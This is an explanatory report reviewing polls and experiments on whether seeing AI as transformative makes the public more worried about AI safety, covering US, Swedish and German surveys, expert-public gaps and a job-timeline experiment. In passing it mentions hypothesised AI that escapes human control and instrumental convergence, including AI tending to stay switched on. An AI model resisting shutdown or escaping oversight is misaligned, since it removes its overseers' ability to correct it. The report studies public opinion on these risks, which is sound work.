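# Does seeing AI as transformative make the public care more about AI safety?

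## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Many people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, expect that anyone who comes to see AI as transformative will also worry about existential risk, and will then press politicians to act. If so, explaining how capable AI is becoming is a way to build support for safety rules. Otherwise, it may not change opinion, or may even make people keener on the technology.

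Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has acted on this expectation in public. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* first defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He then asks what a national security adviser should fear from it, and the first item on his list is that the AI itself might be hostile. He wanted the essay "to jolt people awake". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also described the essay, published in January 2026, as an attempt to provoke a public debate.

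A more explicit version comes from *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 model was new. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work.) Its author thinks that most people who dismiss existential risk do not believe real AGI is coming soon enough to worry about, so visible proof that it is coming could change opinion on a massive scale. The essay cites COVID-19 as a precedent. A few people became alarmed and forcefully told their friends that they should be alarmed too, and average attitudes swung within weeks. Some people already picture AI as the scheming machine of science fiction, and the essay holds that proof would change how urgent this seems to them but not what they believe.

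Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has made a looser prediction. If AI companies' plans start to succeed, with AI doing most office work and people deferring to its judgement, the public may feel that it is losing control and "might well want to stop it". His guest, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, replied that nobody knows how the public would react, and that visible successes in medicine or fraud detection could improve AI's reputation.

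Amodei's approach relies on describing powerful AI to people, while the other two predictions mostly concern how people react when they see it for themselves. The essay on AGI concedes that attempts to make people imagine it have largely failed, at least among those who know the field. So if an experiment found that reading a paragraph about transformative AI changed nobody's mind, that would count against Amodei's approach but would be only weak evidence about the COVID analogy.

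In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects much of the electorate to see within a few years that AI is a big deal, because the share prices, data centres and headlines will be hard to miss. But he doubts that this will make voters care more about AI safety. He does not expect them to see the particular dangers that worry him, such as misuse in biology or models that act unpredictably, which may give little warning. He expects politicians to attach AI to whatever grievance they already campaign on, and to blame it for unemployment from any cause. He also points out that many of AI's loudest critics think the technology is something of a scam, so hostility to AI can grow among people who do not believe in its power. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post from inside the safety field, raises a narrower doubt. It argues that the risk is real but that extinction is the wrong frame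 for building public pressure.

### The claim as a chain

The claim is easier to test as four steps. A person hears someone describe AI as transformative (exposure), comes to believe it (belief), and becomes more worried about safety because of that belief (concern). She then ranks AI higher among the issues she cares about, or acts, for instance by changing her vote or writing to a legislator (priority).

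Concern here means safety concern, the worry that advanced AI will cause severe harm or escape human control, as measured by a survey question. Much of the worry about AI is about other things. Wiblin and Yam report that when Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, 27% wrote about the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 17% about loss of control and 9% about jobs. A poll that asks only whether people are more concerned than excited about AI combines all these worries, so its figure could rise without any change in safety concern.

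One step in the chain doesn't automatically lead to the next, either. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) stresses that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The paper draws on a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions about AI from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the public opinion questions in it concern what people think, so evidence about belief is much easier to find than evidence about action.

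### Framing, priming and salience

In everyday speech, people might say that talk of transformative AI "primes" the public to care about safety. That could refer to either of two processes that media researchers distinguish.

Framing means presenting an issue so that one aspect of it stands out. Priming means making a consideration come to mind more readily, so that it weighs more in later judgements. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, distinguish the two by how they affect the reader's thinking. A frame suggests that two ideas are connected. For example, a news story might imply that a tax should be judged by its effect on unemployment, and a reader who accepts the connection will judge the tax differently. Priming needs no such suggestion because it works through memory. After a month of headlines about AI systems escaping control, a voter asked about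 a new data centre may think of that danger before her power bill, even though she has learned nothing new about data centres.

The everyday claim covers both processes. It usually covers ordinary persuasion too, since people who read that AI will transform the economy by 2030 may not have heard that forecast before. Scheufele and Tewksbury object to calling this framing, because a definition that includes differences in content would include most persuasion. A strict test of framing would give two groups the same forecast, presented to one as a story about corporate power and to the other as a story about human survival. Few texts about transformative AI separate content from presentation this clearly. For most purposes, it is enough to ask whether readers learned something new from a text, changed how they understood what they already knew, or were only reminded of it.

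One detail of the theory favours the claim. A frame fails if it relies on an idea that the audience doesn't already know and the message doesn't supply. But the idea of a machine that turns on its makers is already familiar to many people. Yam was struck by how many of Pew's respondents brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* without prompting.

Salience, which belongs to the last link, is how high people rank an issue among all the issues they care about. Pollsters usually measure it by asking for the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, shows that this question mixes two quantities. One is the issue's importance, meaning the weight a person gives it when she judges politicians. The other is how much of a problem it is, meaning the distance between what she wants and what she is getting. In his model the issue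 she names is the one for which the product of the two is largest:

most important problem = the issue with the highest (importance × problem)

A voter might give AI twice the weight she gives prices but think prices are three times as far from where they should be. AI then scores 2 × 1 and prices score 1 × 3, so she ranks prices above AI. A future catastrophe can score low because the gap between what she wants and what she has today may be close to zero. AI may also rise in the ranking because inflation falls, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

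The wording of the question makes a large difference, as Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found with climate change in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. In September 2009, when the economy was still weak, they randomly assigned 906 Americans to different versions of the question. When asked the traditional question about the most important problem facing the country today, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment and 49% mentioned the economy or unemployment. When asked which problem would be the most serious for the whole world in the future if nobody acted to stop it, 25% mentioned global warming or the environment and 10% mentioned the economy. A telephone survey of 1,005 people found similar results for global warming and the environment, 2% and 21%. Extinction from AI is also a worldwide threat that lies mostly in the future, so the traditional question very probably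 understates how seriously people take it. But it may still be the better guide to what they want politicians to work on this year.

### Rival predictions

The claim predicts that if more people hear AI described as transformative, the public will worry more about AI safety and give it higher priority. At least three other outcomes are possible, and each would look different in the polls.

| What happens | Belief in AI's power | Safety concern | Rank among issues |
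|---|---|---|---|
| The claim holds | rises | rises | rises |
| People become hopeful | rises | flat or falls | no clear change |
| People do not believe the description | flat | flat | flat |
| People agree but do not care more | rises | rises | flat |

Seeing AI as transformative could well make people hopeful, because a powerful technology can cure diseases as well as cause disasters. The people who know AI best tend to be optimistic. In Pew's surveys, 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected harm, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. This is weak evidence about how persuasion would affect everyone else, since people who thought AI harmful would be less likely to make a career of it, as Wiblin and Yam both remark. Dreksler and colleagues find that people outside the profession who understand more about AI are also often more optimistic, though they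 can be more worried about certain risks. Hope and safety concern can therefore rise together in the same person, so researchers have to ask about them separately in a survey.

If readers don't believe a forecast, the chain stops at its second link. The more dramatic the forecast, the more readily they may dismiss it as hype. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang suggest a similar explanation for why only the most distant date in their experiment on AI timelines significantly raised worry about jobs.

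Many people fit the last row of the table, expecting a catastrophe but giving it low priority, so agreement with an alarming statement is poor evidence of priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the people who ranked AI high must have had some other reason. "Don't care" may be too harsh a reading, since some respondents may have given a casual answer to a question they had never considered, and others may see nothing that a politician could do.

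### What each kind of evidence can show

A one-off survey can show whether people who expect AI to be transformative are also more worried about it, but not that the belief caused the worry. Worried people may seek out news about AI and come to believe in its power, or distrust of technology companies may produce both attitudes. The questionnaire can also create part of what it measures, because earlier questions can prime answers to later ones. In 2023 YouGov repeated a poll about AI ending humanity, leaving out the earlier questions about pausing AI research so that they would not influence the answers. The new poll also listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction.

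Even a large and wholly causal gap between believers and everyone else need not mean that a message will do much. Imagine that 70% of the people who believe AI will be transformative are worried about safety, against 50% of the rest, a gap of 20 points. A thousand people read a text, and it converts 10% of them, or 100 people. Before reading, 50 of those 100 were worried. If belief accounts for the entire gap, 70 of them are worried afterwards. That makes 20 more worried people in a thousand, so average concern rises by

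0.10 × 20 = 2 points.

If only half of the gap is causal, the rise is 1 point. This limit applies only to people the text converts. A text could also prime existing believers to think harder about a danger they had already accepted. Still, the limit explains how a survey can find a strong correlation and an experiment can find a tiny effect without either being wrong. It also shows why the COVID analogy would need something much stronger than a text. On the same assumptions, an event that converted half the public would raise concern by 10 points.

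Survey experiments can test for cause. The researcher randomly assigns people to read different texts, or no text, so the groups differ only by chance before they read. Any difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce must then come from the texts. But small effects are hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two percentages is a little over 4 points either way, which is more than the 2 points in the example. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take close to 10,000 people per group. A null result from an ordinary experiment therefore rules out large effects but not small ones.

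Respondents in an experiment read a text more attentively than they would read a headline on their phone. Scheufele and Tewksbury think framing probably depends on that kind of attention, whereas mere exposure may be enough for agenda setting, the process by which heavy coverage of an issue makes audiences think it important. An experiment based on a single careful reading could therefore exaggerate the effect of a frame and miss how months of repeated coverage would change where the issue ranks among the public's concerns.

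Polls taken before and after an event come closer to real conditions. Wiblin mentions nuclear power, which Americans viewed favorably in the 1950s and 1960s but turned against around the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The September 2026 warnings, a new round of public warnings from AI company insiders and the coverage that followed, offer a similar opportunity. But such polls lack a control group. Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% by 2025. Over those years people also started using chatbots, read about deepfakes and heard predictions of mass unemployment, any of which could have moved the figure. A shorter interval and identical wording in both polls help, but Dreksler and colleagues complain that good tracking studies of opinion on AI are scarce. Even two well-matched polls a week apart would show only the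 net change. To find out whether those who became more worried were the same people who had just come to believe in AI's power, a pollster would have to interview the same respondents both times.

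## Are people who expect AI to transform society more worried about it?

The answer depends on what they expect AI to do. People worry less than others if they think AI will make life easier, and more if they think it will escape human control. Few surveys measure how powerful people think AI will be separately from whether they think it will turn out well or badly. Those that do find only a weak link between expecting powerful AI and fearing it.

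### Six forecasts in Sweden

The most detailed figures come from Sweden. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024, which 1,026 adults answered, about a quarter of the random sample of 4,046 invited. For each of six developments, respondents said whether AI would lead to it and, if so, how soon. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, the researchers settled on three groups: optimists, ambivalent people and sceptics.

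| AI will lead to | All | Within ten years | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalent (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| A very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 28% | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Much better living standards | 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| A very large deterioration of democracy | 39% | 28% | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 10% | 11% | 65% | about 11% |
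| Machines that do every job as well as humans | 28% | 13% | – | – | – |

The researchers considered the development in the last row neither good nor bad in itself, so they left that question out of the sorting, and the row has no group figures. The sceptics' figure for superintelligence follows from the other numbers in its row.

The groups make it possible to estimate whether people who expect superintelligence also expect other harms. Out of 1,000 respondents, about 339 expect uncontrollable superintelligence: 51 optimists, 275 ambivalent people and 13 sceptics. If they expect mass unemployment as often as the rest of their group does, which is what this kind of model assumes, the share of them who expect it is

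(51 × 0.21 + 275 × 0.70 + 13 × 0.08) / 339 ≈ 60%.

Among the other 661 respondents, the same method gives about 30%. Of the Swedes who expect uncontrollable superintelligence, 59% expect democracy to deteriorate, compared with 28% of the others. So the first group is about twice as likely as the second to expect these harms.

The wording of the superintelligence question weakens this apparent support for the claim. The question was about machines "beyond human control", so anyone who said yes was predicting a danger as well as a powerful technology. A person who expected superintelligence to arrive and stay under control had to say no.

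People who expect superintelligence are no more likely than everyone else to expect the benefits that a powerful AI could bring. By the same calculation, 81% of them expect medical breakthroughs, against 84% of everyone else, and 34% expect much better living standards, against 45%. If belief in AI's power explained their gloomier answers, they should be more likely to expect these benefits too. People who expect runaway AI tend to expect other bad outcomes, rather than large changes of every kind.

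Also, not all of these people seem to have come to fear AI by thinking about what it will be able to do. More Swedes expect machines beyond human control than expect machines that can do every job, so at least one in twenty Swedes expects machines that humans can't control but that can't do every job. That would be odd if most people started worrying only after concluding that AI would match humans at everything, although the two beliefs are compatible, since a superintelligence might still be bad at some jobs, such as nursing.

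The answers about timing avoid some of this problem because the question about jobs describes only a capability. The date people gave for machines doing every job correlates at 0.41 with their date for mass unemployment and at 0.44 with their date for democratic decline, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with their date for better living standards is higher, at 0.57. People who expect full automation early thus tend to expect both the harms and the benefits early. Each correlation covers only respondents who expected both developments.

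Self-rated knowledge was similarly linked to expecting AI to matter, and had little to do with whether people expected harm. Swedes who said they knew a good deal about AI had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but self-rated knowledge did not significantly predict whether someone was an optimist or ambivalent.

The polling firm Forsa telephoned 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023 for the federal government's press office. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) modelled how the answers depend on one another. About 40% of respondents strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. The figure was 50% among those most certain that AI's output would become indistinguishable from human work, but it was also 44% among those who most firmly rejected that idea, and only 26% among people in between.

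Some respondents may favour the ends of a scale, which would help to produce this U shape. The link between fear and belief in AI's abilities is a little clearer if we include people who only "somewhat" agreed that they were afraid. On that measure, 76% of those most certain of AI's abilities were afraid, compared with 65% and 53% in the two middle groups and 64% of those who firmly disagreed. Belief in AI's usefulness predicts fear much better. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 23% strongly feared uncontrollable AI, compared with 64% of those who strongly disagreed.

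### Experts expect more and fear less

Expectation and fear diverge most when people who work on AI are compared with everyone else. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The table combines their results with those in Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of the same study.

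| View of AI | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| Good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| More concerned than excited about it | 15% | 51% |
| Will mean fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| Will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Will harm elections | 61% | 50% |

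The experts expect AI to do more than the public does but are less worried about it, which seems to count against the claim. However, the two groups may be imagining different kinds of AI. Four in ten American adults thought it likely that AI would come to think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of the experts thought it unlikely. The public therefore expects AI to be less useful but more independent, and independence is the kind of power that safety concerns are about. If so, the survey is compatible with the idea that people who expect autonomous AI fear it more.

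The expert group's gender balance also explains a little of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country, and the overall share was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the group were men. If half had been women, the overall share would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%. Career choice probably matters more because, as Wiblin and Yam said, people who think AI is harmful are less likely to go into the field.

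Although the experts were optimistic, 56% of them worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far, as did about six in ten members of the public.

Experts also disagree, and those more familiar with AI safety tend to worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students on how well they knew several AI safety concepts. Of these respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. The survey also covered scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that concept well, 15% agreed that people can always just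 turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field describes two outlooks behind these answers. Some experts see AI as a tool that people control, and they tend to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Others see future AI as an agent with drives of its own. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The link is modest, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity can account for about 5% of the variation in answers.

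Knowing the arguments for danger differs from expecting AI to be transformative, but Field also asked about something close to that expectation: whether existing methods can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' agreement averaged 3.6, compared with 2.4 for academics and 2.3 for people in industry. Safety researchers agreed least that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. The group that thought AGI most feasible with today's methods was therefore also the most worried, as the claim predicts.

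However, this finding is based on only about ten safety researchers (9% of the sample), most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. People join such a programme because they are already worried. Only about one in ten of the experts Field emailed took part, and those interested in the subject were probably the most likely to reply.

### Why large benefits can make risks look smaller

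Researchers who study risk perception have an explanation for why people who expect the most from AI are optimistic about it: people who see a technology as very useful also tend to see it as safe. Alhakami and Slovic described this inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in 1994, and it recurs in research on technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food.

People probably judge technologies with larger benefits to be less risky because they have a general feeling for or against a technology and bring both judgements into line with it. Someone who likes AI because it helped with her mother's diagnosis may also judge it less likely to cause a catastrophe, although the diagnosis is no evidence about that. If anything, the actual risks and benefits of technologies still in use should tend to rise together, because a society has little reason to keep a technology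 that is both dangerous and useless.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined how these judgements combine. They presented 1,100 Germans with short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as raising living standards or coming to see humans as a threat. There were 71 statements in all, and each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. With every measure on a common scale, the average ratings fit the equation

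value = 0.71 × benefit − 0.50 × risk.

The two terms account for 96% of the differences in value between the statements. Likelihood had no significant relation to value, so on average, whether the public expects a development is almost no help in predicting whether the public welcomes it. This result compares statements, not people, so it does not show whether people who expect more from AI also fear it more.

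A companion study by the same team, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public responded to the 71 statements. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, which matches the American results. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged overall value. Two people could therefore agree on how powerful and how risky AI will be and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

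The inverse relation is only a tendency. The ambivalent Swedes are a large exception, because 81% of them expect medical breakthroughs and about two-thirds expect uncontrollable superintelligence. But the relation suggests that describing transformative AI mainly in terms of cures and abundance could lower safety concern among people who believe the description.

### Trust and first-hand use

Trust influences both how risky AI seems and what people want done about it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement with four statements, one about human extinction and three about harm to the respondent, the country and future generations. People who saw more risk tended to trust AI less (a correlation of −0.43) and AI companies less (−0.39).

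Perceived risk was also the strongest predictor of support for regulation. Among people with similar backgrounds and levels of trust, those whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) showed 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI development and 0.59 more for banning some advanced AI. People who trusted government more showed more support for both policies, while those who trusted AI technology more showed less. Trust in companies was also linked to less support for bans, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived risk. This may be because people who trust the companies see less danger and therefore oppose bans.

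This could matter for the claim because AI companies are among the main sources of forecasts about transformative AI. Someone who trusts a company may believe both its forecast and its assurance that it has the risks under control, and so expect a transformation without worrying about it. The survey had no question about such forecasts, so this is a guess.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT were less concerned about AI than similar people who had not, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Their support for developing AI further was higher by a much larger margin, 0.86 of a point. Apparently many users want the technology to advance but are almost as worried about it as everyone else. The eight worries in the survey included election fakes,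 scams and robot carers, but none was about humans losing control of AI, so the result is weak evidence about safety concern.

Using AI doesn't always reassure people either. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin cited a Pew survey in which 42% of workers who use AI in their jobs expected it to reduce their own opportunities, compared with 30% of workers who don't. Office workers who try AI may discover how much of their work it can do. AI may also have reached the most exposed jobs first.

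### Worry may come first

All of these surveys measure beliefs and worries at the same time, so they cannot rule out that worry comes first and leads people to see AI as powerful. That would fit Pew's finding that the public is more likely than experts to expect AI to think for itself. If worry does come first, teaching people about AI's capabilities won't necessarily make them more worried.

A third trait could also lead people both to expect AI to transform society and to worry about it. Palm and colleagues found more concern about AI among women, among people who think science creates as many problems as it solves, and among those who want scientists to understand every possible problem before releasing new applications. Each of these traits could also shape what people expect from AI. Palm and colleagues compared people who were alike on the traits they measured, but a trait they didn't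 measure could still influence both expectations and worry.

A hidden trait, such as a general sense that technology ends badly, could account for the Swedish pattern even if belief in superintelligence causes no other worry. The model behind the Swedish groups assumes that, within a group, one forecast has no bearing on another. For example, an optimist who expects uncontrollable superintelligence is no more likely than other optimists to expect mass unemployment. In this model, the gap between 60% and 30% appears only because ambivalent people often say yes to both questions. The model's predictions did not differ significantly from people's answers. But the model would fit just as well if some people had become ambivalent because they came to believe in superintelligence.

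Bullock and colleagues call for experiments because their own data could not separate cause from effect. Field's survey included a small one. Each expert read either one of three warnings about future technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the news article did. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were all that kept experts calm, the warnings should have raised concern more. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Another approach is to question the same people before and after they hear the case for concern, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did at a Harvard book talk, although people who attend such a talk are already interested in the subject.

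## Does telling people that transformative AI is near make them more concerned?

Telling people that transformative AI is near probably makes them slightly more worried about jobs, but an early date does not seem to worry them more than a late one. Nobody appears to have run an experiment measuring its effect on concern about AI safety. The best evidence on jobs is a 2025 experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, published in *The Journal of Politics*.

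### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned people to one of three texts that put job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that read no timeline. In all three texts, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses.

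Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job loss. However, when Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, these readers were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, though their support for the policies was no different. Zhang's 2022 paper *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences* had suggested the same about policy support.

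The texts hardly changed people's own forecasts either. Readers expected automation somewhat sooner, but UC Merced says their views on timing were not meaningfully altered, and Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". So exposure mostly failed to produce the belief that might have made AI a higher priority. The experiment is good evidence that a short text does little to convince people that AI will transform work soon, but much weaker evidence about how worried they would be if something did convince them.

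### Why an earlier date should have worried people more

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope proposed in the late 1990s. According to the theory, people think about distant events in the abstract and near ones in detail. Someone moving house next year thinks of a fresh start, but the night before the move she thinks of boxes and the van. Events can also seem distant because they happen far away or to people unlike oneself, or because they seem unlikely.

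Chandran and Menon (2004; a different Menon) applied the theory to warnings about risk. They expected a risk described by the day to feel closer than the same risk described by the year, because people associate days with the near future and years with the distant future. By the same logic, a nurse who reads that AI could replace her in 2026 should picture her own ward and pay cheque, while one who reads 2060 should picture a change in society. The 2026 text should therefore have caused the most worry.

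According to *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* (2025), earlier tests of the theory on climate change had mixed results because the experiments did not vary the different kinds of distance separately. The same problem could affect the experiment on AI. Moving the date from 2060 to 2026 brings the event closer in time, but many readers will also find it less likely, which makes it more distant in another way. The two effects could cancel out, in which case the result would not contradict the theory.

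Some evidence does support the theory, so it is too early to conclude that dates never matter. Choi found in 2023 that people saw more risk in AI, though not more benefit, when its effects were presented as near rather than distant.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

With 2,440 people in four groups, each group had about 610. Suppose that half the control group answers yes to a question about worry. By the usual standard, an experiment can reliably detect an effect if it would have an 80% chance of finding it and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The smallest such difference between two groups is

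2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 610) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the false-alarm standard) and 0.84 (for the 80% standard). On a rating scale, the same sensitivity corresponds to about 0.16 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a small effect.

An 8-point rise would be a lot for a single paragraph of text, though. In the earlier example, where belief made people 20 points more likely to be worried, a text would have to convince 40% of its readers to raise average worry by 8 points (0.40 × 20 = 8). The result therefore rules out the idea that one text with a near date alarms a large part of the public. But an experiment of this size would usually miss a rise of 2 points, so a text could still cause the smaller shifts that a campaign might hope to build up over time.

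Combining the three texts gives about 1,830 readers to compare with 610 people in the control group, which lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference to about 6.5 points. This may be why Menon and Zhang found a clear effect for the texts together but not for most of them separately.

### Did the most distant date cause the most worry?

UC Merced reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* states that the 2060 text caused more worry about losing work within the next decade than the 2026 text did. That would be the opposite of what construal level theory predicts, but it does not follow from UC Merced's account, which compares each text only with the control group.

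Suppose, for illustration, that the 2026 text raised worry by 4 points, the 2030 text by 5 and the 2060 text by 6. With groups of 610, a difference between two groups has to exceed about 5.6 points to be statistically significant, so only the 2060 text would have a significant effect. The average effect of the three texts, 5 points, would also be significant, because the larger combined group lowers the threshold to about 4.6. UC Merced describes this same pattern. Yet the effects of the 2060 and 2026 texts would differ by only 2 points, which could easily be chance.

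The 2060 result could be due to chance. Even if none of the three texts had any effect, comparing each with the same control group would give about a one in eight chance of at least one significant result on a given question. The safest interpretation is that all three texts may have raised worry a little, and that any effect of the date was too small to detect.

UC Merced's account is also not entirely consistent. It says shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", but later says that those who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. The first statement probably refers to small differences that could be due to chance.

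### Did people disbelieve the early dates?

Surveys of what people expected at the time give mixed support to Menon and Zhang's suggestion that the early dates seemed less credible.

The Swedish survey that Fors Connolly and colleagues conducted a few months later supports it. Only 13% of Swedes expected machines to do every job as well as humans within ten years, and many thought that human-level AI was more than 20 years away. A forecast of 2026 or 2030 would have seemed far too early to most of them.

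American figures suggest the opposite. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, US adults expected the first AGI in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. If so, the typical American already expected human-level AI by about 2028, which is close to what the 2026 and 2030 texts said. However, AGI and human-level AI mean almost the same thing, so the three-year gap suggests that many people were guessing what the terms meant. The typical figure may also leave out respondents who answered "never".

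The two surveys therefore suggest different reasons why the early dates did little to raise concern. Readers may not have believed the dates, in which case a more trusted messenger or a visible breakthrough might still alarm them. Or they may have already expected transformative AI by 2030 without being very worried, so better evidence that it is coming would have little effect. The second explanation would be stronger evidence against the claim that belief leads to concern.

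Neither explanation fits the 2060 text easily. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2028 should have been relieved to read that it was 36 years away. A believable forecast of 2060 should raise worry only among people who had expected human-level AI later than that or never. There may be many such people, since 72% of Swedes did not expect AI to ever do every job as well as humans. Readers may instead have paid little attention to the date and reacted to the list of threatened professions, which the control group apparently did not see. This would also explain how a forecast for 2060 could make someone worry about the next ten years.

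A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by asking people for their own forecast before showing them a date, then asking whether they believed that date. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how the credibility of the forecasts affected people's reactions.

### Jobs in 2024 are not loss of control in 2026

The experiment's biggest limitation here is that it measured worry about jobs rather than about safety. The texts described AI replacing workers, and most of the policies were remedies for unemployment. The survey had no question that would have shown whether the 2030 text convinced anyone that AI would escape human control. Worry about jobs can't stand in for concern about safety, because a person can expect to lose her job to a machine that does exactly what its owner wants, and the people who worry most about human extinction may not be at risk of losing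 their jobs.

The results are also old for such a fast-moving subject. In March 2024, less than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, readers judged a forecast for 2026 against the chatbots available then. It is now 2026, and people reading a forecast about the next two years can compare it with much more capable systems. The same experiment might well find less disbelief today, but it might also find that people have become used to such forecasts. Repeating it would be more useful than arguing about which is likelier.

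### Descriptions of harm have larger effects

Other experiments have changed people's attitudes to AI much more, by describing its benefits or harms rather than changing a date. One was part of the May 2024 survey by Palm and colleagues. After reading a one-sentence definition of AI, 829 people read a mock news article about its benefits, 877 read one about its risks, and a control group of 1,330 read nothing more. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, policing and education. On education, the benefits article described AI giving pupils lessons suited to their needs, while the risks article warned that pupils might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

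| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all problems before release | no significant change | +0.31 |

Both articles presented AI as a technology that would change everyday life, yet they moved opinion in opposite directions. This suggests that people's concern depends more on whether they expect AI to help or hurt them than on how powerful they think it is. The risks article had the larger effect, and its effect on expectations for daily life was about twice as large. Bad news may be more persuasive than good news, or the risks article may have used more vivid examples.

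The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so the effects are probably somewhat larger than they would be in ordinary life. The control group had no article to skim, so the filter may also have made the groups differ in patience or interest. Shorter messages have less effect. In an experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some people read one sentence about AI solving the world's problems and others read one about its dangers. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

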